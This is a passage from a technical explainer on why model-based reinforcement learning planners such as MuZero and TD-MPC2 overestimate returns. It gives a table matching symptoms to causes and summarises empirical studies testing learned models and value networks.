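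Where no simulator exists, the builder can train a stochastic model on the same data. The loss must suit the new model because, according to Voelcker and colleagues' result, the ordinary MuZero loss would introduce a new error. The new model may also predict better for reasons unrelated to how it handles randomness. The builder can check for this by repeating the swap in a deterministic version of the task, where any benefit from representing random outcomes should disappear.

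### Match the pattern to a cause

In the table, clairvoyant planning means that the planner acts as if it knew or could choose the outcomes in advance.

| Pattern | Probable cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that leaves every average unchanged raises the prediction, and more samples per action don't lower it | Clairvoyant planning | Noisier value estimates, if the builder retrained the agent |
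| The plan earns less than predicted when the agent follows it blindly, but recordings of the same actions match the prediction | Confounding | A small number of lucky recordings |
| The gap shrinks with more samples per action and grows with more candidate plans | Selection from noisy estimates | Rare bad outcomes that small samples miss |
| The gap is largest for rarely recorded actions and remains when the builder removes all randomness | Model error on unfamiliar actions | Errors in the value network |
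| The gap disappears with the true simulator | An error in the learned model | Missing outcomes, confounding and unfamiliar actions all fit |
| More simulations raise the prediction but lower the actual return | Unclear | All four causes fit |
| The agent earns more than predicted | Deliberately low value estimates | A planner that ignores the agent's ability to react, or values learned from a weaker policy |

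Overestimates from confounding and from unfamiliar actions are easy to mix up, because using the true simulator removes both. The recordings help to separate them. In the forest, the data contains many episodes with "visit, then hug", and their average return is 0.85, whereas an unfamiliar plan has few or no matching recordings. Removing the environment's randomness also helps. If the model receives all the relevant information at the start, this removes confounding but not errors on unfamiliar actions.

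Evaluating the chosen plan again on fresh samples corrects the prediction whether the overestimate came from clairvoyant planning or from selection from noisy estimates, so the builder can't distinguish the two causes with this test alone. The builder can distinguish them by varying the number of samples per action.

An agent can have several of these faults at once, so after repairing one, a builder should measure the gap again before looking for the next.

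### How researchers have tested MuZero's model

Three studies of trained MuZero agents show how to measure parts of the problem, but none of them varied the amount of chance.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the same sequence earned in the real environment. For actions chosen by the agent itself, the prediction errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew as the horizon approached the limit of ten steps, or five in Breakout.

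They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. At least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors in predictions about the better policies that the same agent learned later. A planner needs such predictions to find a better policy.

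He and colleagues isolated the model's effect on planning by replacing the value network in the search with simulated random play. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one, each with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was much smaller than with the true model. The policy network kept the search close to familiar actions, where the learned model was more accurate.

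All three environments were deterministic, so random outcomes can't have caused the errors. This makes the study a useful control, since it shows that MuZero's predictions about unfamiliar plans can be wrong even when nothing is random. He and colleagues measured the absolute size of each error, so their figures don't show whether the model was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a network that turns latent states back into images. They used it on small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the predicted positions stayed accurate for a few steps and became blurry after about 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished. The ghosts in Ms. Pacman were already unclear when the network drew the current screen, so their blur in predicted screens isn't evidence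 that the model averaged over several possible positions.

They also measured how much the predicted values changed when the model had to predict several steps ahead instead of seeing the real observation. Averaging over 15 or 30 predictions greatly reduced this error in Go, where overestimates and underestimates probably cancelled out. It made no significant difference in Pong, where the errors seemed to go in one direction. Averaging within a search tree therefore can't be expected to correct an optimistic bias that all the predictions share. The test compares MuZero's predictions with its own value estimates, not with actual returns, so it would miss any bias that makes both too high by the same amount.

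More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores dropped once the search used thousands of simulations, which Guei and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the predicted values. They didn't vary how random the games were, so any of the causes in the table could explain the drop.

Hamrick and colleagues tested the widest range of tasks, eight in all, from Atari, Go, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), robot control and Minipacman. In most of them, limiting the search tree to a few steps during training made little difference. Turning off search in a fully trained agent lowered its score by only 7.4 points, on a scale where the full agent scores 100. With 625 simulations, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points below their normal result. Replacing the learned model with the simulator raised scores by a median of only about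 2 points.

The value network caused a larger failure. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that tries all actions evenly, performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. The new search tried actions to which the policy network gave low probability, and the value estimates for those actions were probably less accurate. A builder who tests only the dynamics model would miss this source of error.

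Among these tasks, only Minipacman has explicitly random events, the movements of its ghosts, although in Go neither player can predict the opponent's moves. On unfamiliar Minipacman mazes, scores dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but only at 3,125 with the simulator, so the learned model was partly responsible for the drop. The test doesn't show whether the random ghosts or the new mazes caused the model's errors. Distinguishing between them would require comparing the same agents with random and predictable ghosts.

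### Overestimates without random outcomes

More recent work has measured overestimated values directly, mostly in robot simulations with deterministic physics. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with average discounted returns over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15 per cent too high when a simple hopping robot had to stand and 2,159 per cent too high when a humanoid with hands had to run. These figures are for the policy network acting without search, so they measure the error in the values the planner relies on, not the optimism gap of the whole agent.

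Lin and colleagues blame a mismatch between two policies. The search chooses the actions that go into the training data, but the value network learns to evaluate the policy network, which would often choose differently. If the search avoids an overvalued action, the agent never tries it and so never corrects its value estimate.

Chang and colleagues compared value estimates with the returns of the policy used to act, including its search. They added search to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without it, and found overestimated values in nearly every task. Search helped only in the task where the overestimate was smallest.

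A small prediction error didn't guarantee that search would help. On a humanoid standing task, MR.Q's predictions of total return were off by about 4 points, and adding search lowered its score by 757. TD-MPC2's predictions were off by about 41 points, yet search raised its score by 234. The builder therefore has to compare predictions with returns while search is running, because a model that is accurate on ordinary behaviour may be wrong about the actions search selects.

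The same value network can overestimate one policy and underestimate another. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used a version of TD-MPC2 trained without search to evaluate a much stronger agent that controlled a running dog. The estimates were far too low and almost the same for every episode, probably because the training data lacked the actions that lead to high returns. The errors were much smaller when the model was trained with search. A negative gap can therefore come from a value network that wasn't trained on actions like those of the policy it evaluates, rather than from cautious planning.

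*AnyGoal* (2026) offers a way to test models on unfamiliar actions. Its models learn from one set of trajectories, then predict both similar trajectories and trajectories toward different goals. The test measures how much the prediction error rises over 5 and 25 steps, and how often a planner succeeds with each model. It uses both measures because a model that generates images can have a low average error and still miss a small change that decides the task. To test for optimism as well, a builder would have to record the return the planner predicted in each trial.
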